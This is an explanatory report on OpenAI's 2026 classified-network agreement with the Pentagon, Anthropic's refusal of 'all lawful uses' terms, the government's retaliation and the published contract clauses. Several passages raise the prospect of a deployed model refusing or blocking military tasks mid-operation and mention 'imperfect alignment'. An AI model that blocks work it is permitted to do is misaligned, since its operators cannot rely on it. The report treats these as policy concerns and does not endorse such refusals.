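# OpenAI's classified-use agreement with the Pentagon and the backlash against it, February–March 2026

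## The companies, the contracts and the order of events

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, agreed to let the US Department of Defense run its AI models on classified networks. Hours earlier President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models of a rival, Anthropic, which had refused the department's terms. OpenAI then faced objections from its staff, a consumer boycott and street protests, and by 2 March it had announced new contract wording on domestic surveillance and on intelligence agencies. The full contract is not public. Outsiders know it through evidence of varying reliability: the clauses OpenAI chose to publish, partly blacked-out documents that journalists obtained by suing the government, and what the parties and unnamed sources told the press.

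The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary designation since an executive order of 5 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). "The Pentagon" refers to the same department.

### People and offices

Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, announced the agreement himself. In April 2025 he told a former head of the National Security Agency that OpenAI "really wants to engage in national security areas", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025). Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, worked at OpenAI before co-founding the company, which makes the Claude models. The central figure on the government's side is Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, who uses the title Secretary of War.

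Emil Michael, who serves under Hegseth, is the department's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer. Hegseth has put him in charge of the department's innovation bodies, as Michael's office sets out in *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. One of these is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which writes the department's AI strategy and policy and tries to get its branches to adopt the technology. The CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 Steve Feinberg, who holds that post, moved it under Michael. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion", while supporters of the move defend it as a way to get AI from the laboratory to the field faster. The CDAO had signed the AI companies' contracts, and it answered to Michael by the time the terms came into dispute.

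### From a ban on military use to four Pentagon contracts

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses and weapons development. The version introduced that week dropped the general ban on military use. It told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm. OpenAI had not announced the change; The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed it. The company said the rewrite was meant to make the policies clearer. Its spokesperson later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

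Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the emphasis had moved from safety to legality. Much of warfare and weapons development is lawful, so a rule based on legality can permit uses that the old rule prohibited. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of military technology, thought the narrower word "weapons" left OpenAI free to support the systems around a weapon, including command and control. The policy still prohibited weapons work when they commented, and neither could point to a military contract, but Khlaaf's distinction between safety and legality became the centre of the argument two years later.

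The Pentagon awarded OpenAI its contract on 16 June 2025. Awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI followed within a month. On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced all four, each with a ceiling of $200 million, in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies to Address National Security Mission* (2025). "Frontier" refers to the most advanced models of the day.

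All four are "prototype other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as flexible but legally binding instruments that the Pentagon uses to fund research and prototypes without applying all the rules of a traditional contract. The department can therefore sign quickly and revise the deal as the work goes on. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from the federal cost accounting standards, with no subcontracting plan required.

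The $200 million figure is the most the Pentagon may spend under the agreement, not the amount it has paid. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998, about one per cent of that ceiling, when it made the award to OpenAI, and HigherGov's entry, last updated on 31 March 2026, still lists a total of about $2 million. An amendment has moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. Losing such a contract would cost a company of OpenAI's or Anthropic's size little in direct revenue, though it might affect the company's other business.

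From the start, OpenAI and the Pentagon described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote of improving administration: health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchases, and "proactive cyber defense". It said every use had to comply with its usage policies. In its notice of the same award, the Pentagon referred to national security challenges in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". SiliconANGLE noted at the time that OpenAI's post did not use the word "warfighting". Anthropic promised prototypes fine-tuned (further trained) on the department's data, help in anticipating how adversaries might use AI, and an exchange of technical findings.

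The contract papers support the Pentagon's broader description. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, and its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reported that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications included warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would report on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, forecast the risks of their own coming models, comment on the department's strategy, and join it in tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through.

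Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this last duty was a conflict of interest, since a company has reasons to stress some dangers and pass over others. That is a fair objection to relying on those forecasts alone. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at Cambridge, argued that companies that had signed up to work on "autonomous systems" in 2025 could hardly present autonomous weapons as a firm limit in 2026. Her argument is weaker, because the contract language lists autonomous systems as one area of work alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and the term covers much more than weapons that pick their own targets.

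### Unclassified and classified networks

A classified network is a computer network for information that the government restricts on national security grounds. It is separate from the public internet, and only people with security clearances may use it. Information is graded "secret" if leaking it could seriously damage national security, according to the German broadcaster DW's coverage of the Pentagon's later AI deals.

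GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's best-known AI service, is a portal through which some three million military and civilian staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) gives its certification as "Controlled Unclassified Information" at "Impact Level 5", which means staff may enter sensitive material but nothing classified. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a special version of ChatGPT for the portal, to summarise guidance, draft procurement papers and prepare compliance checklists. The classified agreement, which followed less than three weeks later, concerns a different system.

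Even the unclassified version of ChatGPT took more than six months to arrive. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who called preparing a model for GenAI.mil "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, assemble the data and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. OpenAI expected to finish in early July, but ChatGPT went live on the portal on 31 August.

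A classified network has its own machines, users and data, so approval for GenAI.mil does not carry over to it, and the company's engineers need clearances to work there. Staff use classified systems to analyse intelligence and plan operations, while officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want the GenAI.mil models used for combat. Anthropic was the first onto classified networks, where Claude was already running by July 2025 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. xAI had also signed for classified use before OpenAI did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI*. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it came later because it had not thought its safeguards were ready.

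### The terms in dispute

The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "all lawful purposes", also reported as "any lawful use", a standard that lets the customer use a model for anything the law does not forbid. AI companies' usage policies ordinarily prohibit some lawful uses too, and the Pentagon's standard removes those extra restrictions unless the contract restores some of them. Hegseth made the standard general policy in a strategy memorandum he signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not reliably do what its users intend.

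The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates Hegseth's speech on the new agenda to 12 January. When he announced that month that xAI's model, Grok, would join the Pentagon's systems, he also criticised models that "won't allow you to fight wars". *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this criticism was aimed at Anthropic.

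A red line is a use that a company says it will not allow, whatever the customer wants. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) sets out Anthropic's two red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (those that select and engage targets with no human involved). OpenAI lists mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit scoring. The force of a red line depends on the contract's wording and on whether the company can detect and stop a breach, because a blog post alone does not bind anyone.

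A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the use of that supplier's products in defence work. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) described the planned designation of Anthropic as barring military contractors and suppliers from doing any business with the company.

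The last two terms, cloud and edge deployment, describe where a model runs. A cloud model runs in data centres and users reach it over a network, while an edge model runs on the device itself; Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* gives aircraft and drones as examples. An edge model can keep working when the connection fails, but its maker is less able to monitor or update it. OpenAI agreed to cloud deployment only and treats that restriction as one of its main safeguards against autonomous weapons.

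### January to March 2026

The table uses US dates because several announcements came late in the evening. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Rejects Government Use of Its AI for Surveillance and Weapons* reproduces Altman's post on the agreement with the date 28 February, while Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) places the announcement late on Friday, 27 February. The dates for the government's moves against Anthropic and for the lawsuits come from Hendrix's *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026).

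| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth signs the AI strategy memorandum with its "any lawful use" instruction. |
| 12 January | Hegseth presents the department's "AI-first" agenda in a speech. |
| 9 February | OpenAI announces a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work on GenAI.mil. |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. |
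| 26 February | Amodei publishes Anthropic's refusal. |
| 26 February | Altman sends OpenAI's staff a memo on the dispute. |
| 27 February | Trump directs federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. |
| 27 February | Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk. |
| 27 February | Altman tells a staff meeting that a deal with the Pentagon is taking shape. |
| 27 February, late evening | Altman announces the agreement on X. |
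| 28 February | OpenAI publishes its account of the agreement, with contract excerpts. |
| 2 March, late evening | OpenAI publishes added wording on surveillance and intelligence agencies. |
| 3 March | Axios reports that the parties have not yet formally signed the revised agreement. |
| 3 March | OpenAI holds a staff meeting on the agreement. |
| 4 March | The Financial Times reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon have reopened talks. |
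| 4 March | The Washington Post reports that the US military is using Claude in the war against Iran. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues the government in a federal court in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington. |
| 24 March | Judge Rita Lin hears Anthropic's request for an injunction in San Francisco. |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the ban on Anthropic and its supply-chain risk designation. |

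## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

### Claude on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin's *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026) bases these dates on sworn statements by Anthropic's executives. Claude Gov can analyse documents marked "Top Secret", and it refuses fewer military requests than the public version does. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the government's uses of Claude.

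Anthropic wrote a government addendum to its usage policy that lifts some of the civilian restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), agencies may, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence that they have lawfully collected. The terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While such limits were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. Lin found no sign that the department had objected to the policy or considered the company a security risk before the dispute.

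### What the Pentagon asked Anthropic to change

Emil Michael read the AI companies' contracts after he took over the department's AI work in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's had "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He blamed the Biden administration for signing the first deals. Biden was in office when the Palantir deployment began, but Claude Gov and Anthropic's $200 million agreement both date from Trump's second term.

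The talks began that autumn over putting Claude on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy there and permit "all lawful uses". It then extended the demand to every present and future deployment, including those on classified networks. Anthropic says it accepted the new standard except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This partly reconciles Michael's 25 pages with Anthropic's "two narrow exceptions", since he was describing the contracts he inherited and the company was describing the restrictions it still wanted after offering to give up the rest.

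Michael tested the exceptions against hypothetical attacks. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base, too many for people to stop, but an AI-guided laser could shoot them down. He said Anthropic granted an exception for that. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic called his account of the missile exchange "patently false". Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reported a similar conflict between unnamed sources. People close to the administration said Amodei had told the Pentagon to check with the company during an attack, while people familiar with Anthropic's view said it had made an offer on missile defence.

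Neither side has produced a record of the meeting. If Michael is right, the arrangement was useless, because nobody can get a supplier's permission in 90 seconds. But even by his account, Anthropic was willing to accommodate defensive systems, and he objected to having to ask permission.

### Anthropic's case against the two uses

Amodei argued that legality is too weak a test for surveillance. Federal agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a capable model can automatically assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life, for a very large number of people. Amodei wrote that where such surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up". A contract that permits every lawful use would therefore permit surveillance of this kind where it is legal.

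Anthropic also warned in court that if an agency used Claude for large-scale surveillance, the model might retrieve far more information than anyone intended and accidentally break privacy laws. The company did not object to foreign intelligence or counterintelligence work.

Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons because it considers current models too unreliable. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But a language model picks its words by sampling from probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and it can state falsehoods with confidence. Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude for killing without human oversight. Amodei wrote that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable,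 but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* summarises an essay by Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025. She thought Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was less principled than it looked, because it left the company free to support weapons with no human oversight once the models improved. The position does allow this, though Amodei had stated the condition openly. Shoker also noted that a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, so Anthropic was asking for something close to existing rules. She suggested that the Pentagon forced a confrontation anyway partly as a show of strength, since giving way would have set a precedent for its dealings with other suppliers.

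### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic feared. Sean Parnell, its chief spokesman, wrote on 26 February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Michael told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance was not the department's business, saying "we're not the FBI". Officials argued that the contract did not need to address these uses because federal law already forbids mass surveillance and internal policy already restricts fully autonomous weapons, CBS News reported. Michael also said that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

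Officials also argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a software supplier, answer for military decisions. Hegseth told Amodei that no company would dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites a senior administration official who said that a considerable grey area surrounded both of Anthropic's categories, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each case with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block one. Michael said he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need.

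He openly wanted some autonomy in weapons. Golden Dome, a planned missile shield partly based in space, would have to tell warheads from decoys and choose an interceptor faster than a person could. He cited China's actions and told CBS News that the Pentagon would never promise a company in writing that it would not defend itself.

He thought Anthropic was inconsistent about data. AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, he told Pirate Wires, "but I can't do that?" The criticism is fair, although a government has powers over the people it profiles that a software company lacks.

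The argument from the department's authority is stronger than the argument that the law already sets limits. Lin ruled against the government on almost everything else, but she accepted that the department may decide which AI products it uses and may replace Claude with a model whose maker allows all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed. The argument about legal limits doesn't answer Amodei, who was objecting to what the law allows. Moreover, the restrictions on autonomous weapons are the department's own policy, which it can change without asking a supplier.

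### The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro

In early January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel were killed. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not establish what Claude did.

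Accounts differ over what Anthropic did afterwards. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relays a milder version from the Wall Street Journal, in which an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the model had been used. Fortune (2026), citing The Hill, reported that the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval. Michael gave the most serious account, telling Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been "trying to get classified information" and had implied that it might withdraw its software or add a guardrail to stop an operation it disliked.

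Anthropic denied all this. It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, or with partners including Palantir, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Amodei repeated the denial to Hegseth in person.

That wording does not rule out that someone at Anthropic asked Palantir a question, and *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that the company described the inquiry as routine. Some exchange probably took place. The claim that it was a threat rests on one Palantir executive's impression, passed on by officials who were by then in a contract dispute with Anthropic. In his court declaration, Michael mentioned only a comment by an unnamed executive to a software vendor and identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. Neither side has argued that the raid broke the terms. Michael wrote that they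 clearly permitted it, and a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied.

The episode alarmed the Pentagon's leaders, whatever the executive said. Claude was then the only model available on the classified systems, and Michael recalled wondering what would happen if the software failed in the next such operation, or if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". He raised the question with Hegseth, and called it a "whoa moment" for the whole leadership.

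Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, later answered part of this fear under oath. He stated that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on classified systems that contractors operate and that have no outside connection. Michael did not contest this in his reply. This rules out a remote shutdown in the middle of a raid, but the model could still refuse because of its training, so Michael's worry was not baseless. The same isolation would also have made it hard for Anthropic to notice a breach of its red lines, leaving the company to rely on the contract and the model's training.

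### The ultimatum and the reply, 24 to 26 February

By mid-February officials were threatening Anthropic through the press. Parnell told Axios that the relationship was under review (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). A source inside the Pentagon said the department was close to naming the company a supply-chain risk and would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand".

On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon, with Michael, Parnell, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and the department's top lawyer also present. The meeting lasted less than an hour. One official called it "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source described it as cordial, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", then gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to accept all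 lawful uses.

The first of his two threats was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he said would cut the company off from the department, anyone affiliated with it and other agencies. Far more than one contract was at stake, because Anthropic had projected several hundred million dollars of recurring public-sector revenue for 2026 and billions over five years.

The second was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts that national defence requires. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up the supply of vaccines and ventilators. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim would be to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. A defence consultant thought Anthropic could fight this in court by arguing that the act covers products already on the commercial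 market, not software custom-built for sensitive government work. The Pentagon later dropped the idea, according to *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a New York Times account by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes, based on interviews with a dozen people.

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treats Anthropic as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to national security. Axios had reported them as alternatives, which the government could threaten without contradicting itself. But after the meeting a senior Pentagon official told NBC News that the department would do both, which would have required it to find Claude both dangerous and indispensable.

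On the night of 25 February the Pentagon sent new contract language, which it called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). Michael told CBS News that the military had made "some very good concessions". The military would acknowledge in writing the laws that restrict its surveillance of Americans and its own long-standing policies on autonomous weapons. However, this acknowledgement would not commit the military to the existing rules if they later changed, and it would add no limits on uses the rules don't cover.

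Anthropic rejected the offer the next day. It said the text "made virtually no progress" on either exception (Axios, *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable*, 2026) and came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). Amodei wrote in his statement that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He accepted that the department could choose another contractor, and said that if it did, Anthropic would help with the handover and keep its models available for as long as the military needed them. That evening Michael called Amodei a liar on X and said he had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military personally.

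### The last day of talks

Negotiations continued after Amodei's refusal. People on both sides told Frenkel and colleagues that by Friday 27 February the two sides disagreed over only a few words about surveillance.

The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reported, from a single source familiar with the negotiations, that earlier drafts had qualified pledges against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons with phrases such as "as appropriate". These phrases would have let the administration decide for itself when a pledge applied. According to the same source, Anthropic heard on Friday morning that Hegseth's team would take them out, which apparently removed one obstacle. CBS News had heard a similar complaint about "escape hatches" from a person who described Anthropic's view. Neither side has published the drafts, so outsiders cannot check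 how much the phrases would have allowed.

The other obstacle was commercial data. In a call that afternoon, Michael asked Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified data on Americans bought in bulk, such as their locations and browsing records. The Atlantic's list, as The Decoder reports it, also included search histories, questions put to chatbots and credit card transactions. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act if the Pentagon made a legally binding promise not to use Claude on the commercial data, but the Pentagon refused.

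The dispute over bulk data is the best-documented part of the negotiation. Frenkel and colleagues relied on unnamed people, but Amodei gave the same account in an internal memo that The Verge (2026) quoted. He wrote that near the end of the negotiation, the department offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", the one line that matched the use Anthropic feared most. SecurityWeek reported that Michael also complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its system.

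Parnell's assurance and Michael's request can both be sincere if the Pentagon does not regard analyzing purchased data as surveillance. Anthropic regarded it as surveillance, so a promise to obey surveillance law would not have addressed the company's main worry.

Autonomous weapons seem to have mattered less by then, although Anthropic's statement that night still described an impasse over both exceptions. The negotiators had at some point discussed keeping Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons, an arrangement that OpenAI later accepted. The Decoder reports that Anthropic turned this down because a model in a distant data centre could still make battlefield decisions for a drone connected to it.

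### Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement

Trump told Hegseth on Friday morning that he had a post ready. He published it on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m., 74 minutes before the deadline, while the negotiators were still talking. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Department of War, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

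The order also covered agencies outside the military. Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer have used Claude to design its website.

The talks continued for a little over an hour. Shortly before 5:01 Michael asked for Amodei to join the call and settle the wording. Anthropic's executives told him that Amodei was meeting his own team and needed more time. Michael already had the outline of an agreement with OpenAI, and the Pentagon did not extend the deadline. The people who spoke to Frenkel and colleagues blamed the collapse partly on dislike between the men involved, and said that Michael preferred Altman to Amodei. The president had his order ready before the final call began, so a few more minutes probably would not have saved the deal.

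At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Yet Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months, despite the supposed risk to national security. A week later, the military was still using Claude to help identify potential targets in the war with Iran, Ma reported.

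Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It said that Hegseth had no legal authority for so wide a ban, and that a designation under the statute could cover contractors' use of Claude on Department of War contracts but not their use of it for other customers. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) says that the formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's post and matched this reading. A government lawyer later conceded in court that Hegseth's sentence about contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Anthropic sued on 9 March, and in August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports.

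## The agreement of 27 February: how it was made and what it permits

### From Altman's memo to the announcement

On the evening of Thursday 26 February, the day Amodei published his refusal, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". He wrote that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and wanted people to stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He called these "our main red lines". On Friday, the day of Anthropic's deadline, Bond and Brumfiel (2026) reported the memo for NPR as support for OpenAI's rival, in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*.

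In the same memo, Altman said he would ask for a contract covering "any use except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). His examples of the exceptions were domestic surveillance and "autonomous offensive weapons". So a day before the announcement, Altman had already accepted legality as the general test and was relying on the limits of cloud deployment to exclude some lawful uses. Anthropic wanted to prevent largely the same uses, but it wanted its two exceptions to hold even where a use was legal.

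Sources told Axios that talks on moving ChatGPT onto classified networks had sped up during the Anthropic dispute, and Altman mentioned meetings "over the past couple of days". The Pentagon had told OpenAI and Google that they would have to accept use for all lawful purposes. The Decoder reported that Altman negotiated the deal within a day, while *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) puts the negotiation at a few days. The shorter figure probably covers only the last stage.

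Altman told the whole staff at a meeting on Friday afternoon that an agreement was emerging. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) bases its account on an attendee and a summary of the meeting. The meeting came just after Trump's post of 3:47 p.m., so it may have begun before Anthropic's deadline passed. Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack, meaning the technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use. If the model refused a task, he said, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. He also said officials were willing to put OpenAI's red lines into the contract.

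Two of the company's national security officials, Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, also spoke. One of them blamed the breakdown with Anthropic on Amodei, who had offended the department's leaders, partly through his blog posts. Staff heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leadership. The leaders worried that AI-driven surveillance could threaten democracy, but they seemed to accept that national security officers cannot do their jobs without spying on adversaries abroad. OpenAI's published red line covers only domestic surveillance.

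A few hours later Altman announced the agreement on X. He named two principles, "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force", and wrote that the Pentagon "reflects them in law and policy". He asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company. Field reported in The Verge article *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* that Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary in the Trump administration, called the deal a "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". OpenAI wrote the next day that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Nobody has published the drafts Anthropic saw, so outsiders cannot check how close the two offers were.

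### The question-and-answer session on X

OpenAI published its contract excerpts on Saturday 28 February. That night Altman took questions on X with Mulligan and Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at the company. Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He said he had hurried the deal to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. If that worked, he said, "we will look like geniuses", and if it failed, people would go on calling OpenAI "rushed and uncareful".

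Many of the questions touched on whether the government should nationalise AI development. Altman said he had long thought it might be better if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) were a government project, but that this seemed unlikely. He defended the authority of elected leaders over AI companies and called the designation of Anthropic "a very bad decision" that he hoped the department would reverse.

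Altman's account of his motives is hard to test. He criticised the designation publicly, at some risk to OpenAI's new relationship with the Pentagon. But the deal also gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude on the day it cut Anthropic off. Axios' sources did not consider xAI's Grok, the other model available on the Pentagon's terms, a full substitute. The agreement therefore made it easier for the government to do without Anthropic, whatever Altman intended.

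### "All lawful purposes"

OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract. It says government rules prevent it from releasing the rest because the agreement covers a classified system. One paragraph covers intelligence work and contains the surveillance wording, which the parties revised within days. The other opens by giving the department broad permission to use "the AI System for all lawful purposes", provided the use is also consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

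As far as an outsider can tell, these conditions add little. The word "lawful" already covers consistency with the law, the Pentagon decides what its operations require, and the excerpt names no protocols.

The permission is broad because American law forbids very few military uses of AI outright. In Re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a post by a former CIA lawyer who calls himself fairly hawkish, reviews the possible sources of a prohibition. A few statutes restrict particular weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, but none concerns AI. Someone could argue that the Constitution requires a human officer to direct the use of force, but no court has ruled on this. The department's regulations deal more with testing and compliance than with forbidden uses.

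He also explains why legal uncertainty favours the Pentagon. A customer does not breach a "lawful purposes" clause by doing something that is only arguably illegal, and few national security practices are clearly illegal because so few cases reach a judgment. One of his examples is a fleet of autonomous drones stationed around the world with orders to attack a country's leader whenever the software determines that an attack would be in America's interest. He thinks this should be illegal, but that the department's lawyers could make a respectable argument that it is not. To rule on the question, a court would first have to find that someone had standing to sue even though no attack had happened, and that the dispute was not a political matter for the other branches. He chose such cases to show how much the standard could permit, not to predict what the Pentagon will do.

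Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, points out that when the technology is used, the government is the first and often the only party to interpret "lawful". A contractor who disagrees usually has to dispute that interpretation months or years later.

The excerpts apply the same standard to policing, barring the Pentagon from using the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act generally keeps the armed forces out of civilian law enforcement, but a president can get around it by invoking the Insurrection Act. In Re Arkansas adds that there is a plausible argument that courts cannot review the president's finding that an insurrection exists.

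### The weapons clause

OpenAI's stated red line on weapons rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. The published contract language is weaker. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no rule requires human control, the contract's general permission for lawful purposes applies.

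The excerpt does not define "independently" either. If an officer launches a group of drones and a model then picks their targets, the Pentagon could say that the model acted independently or that it carried out the officer's decision.

OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, is also conditional in the contract. The system may not take over such decisions if they "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". The clause therefore covers only decisions that a law, regulation or policy reserves for a person.

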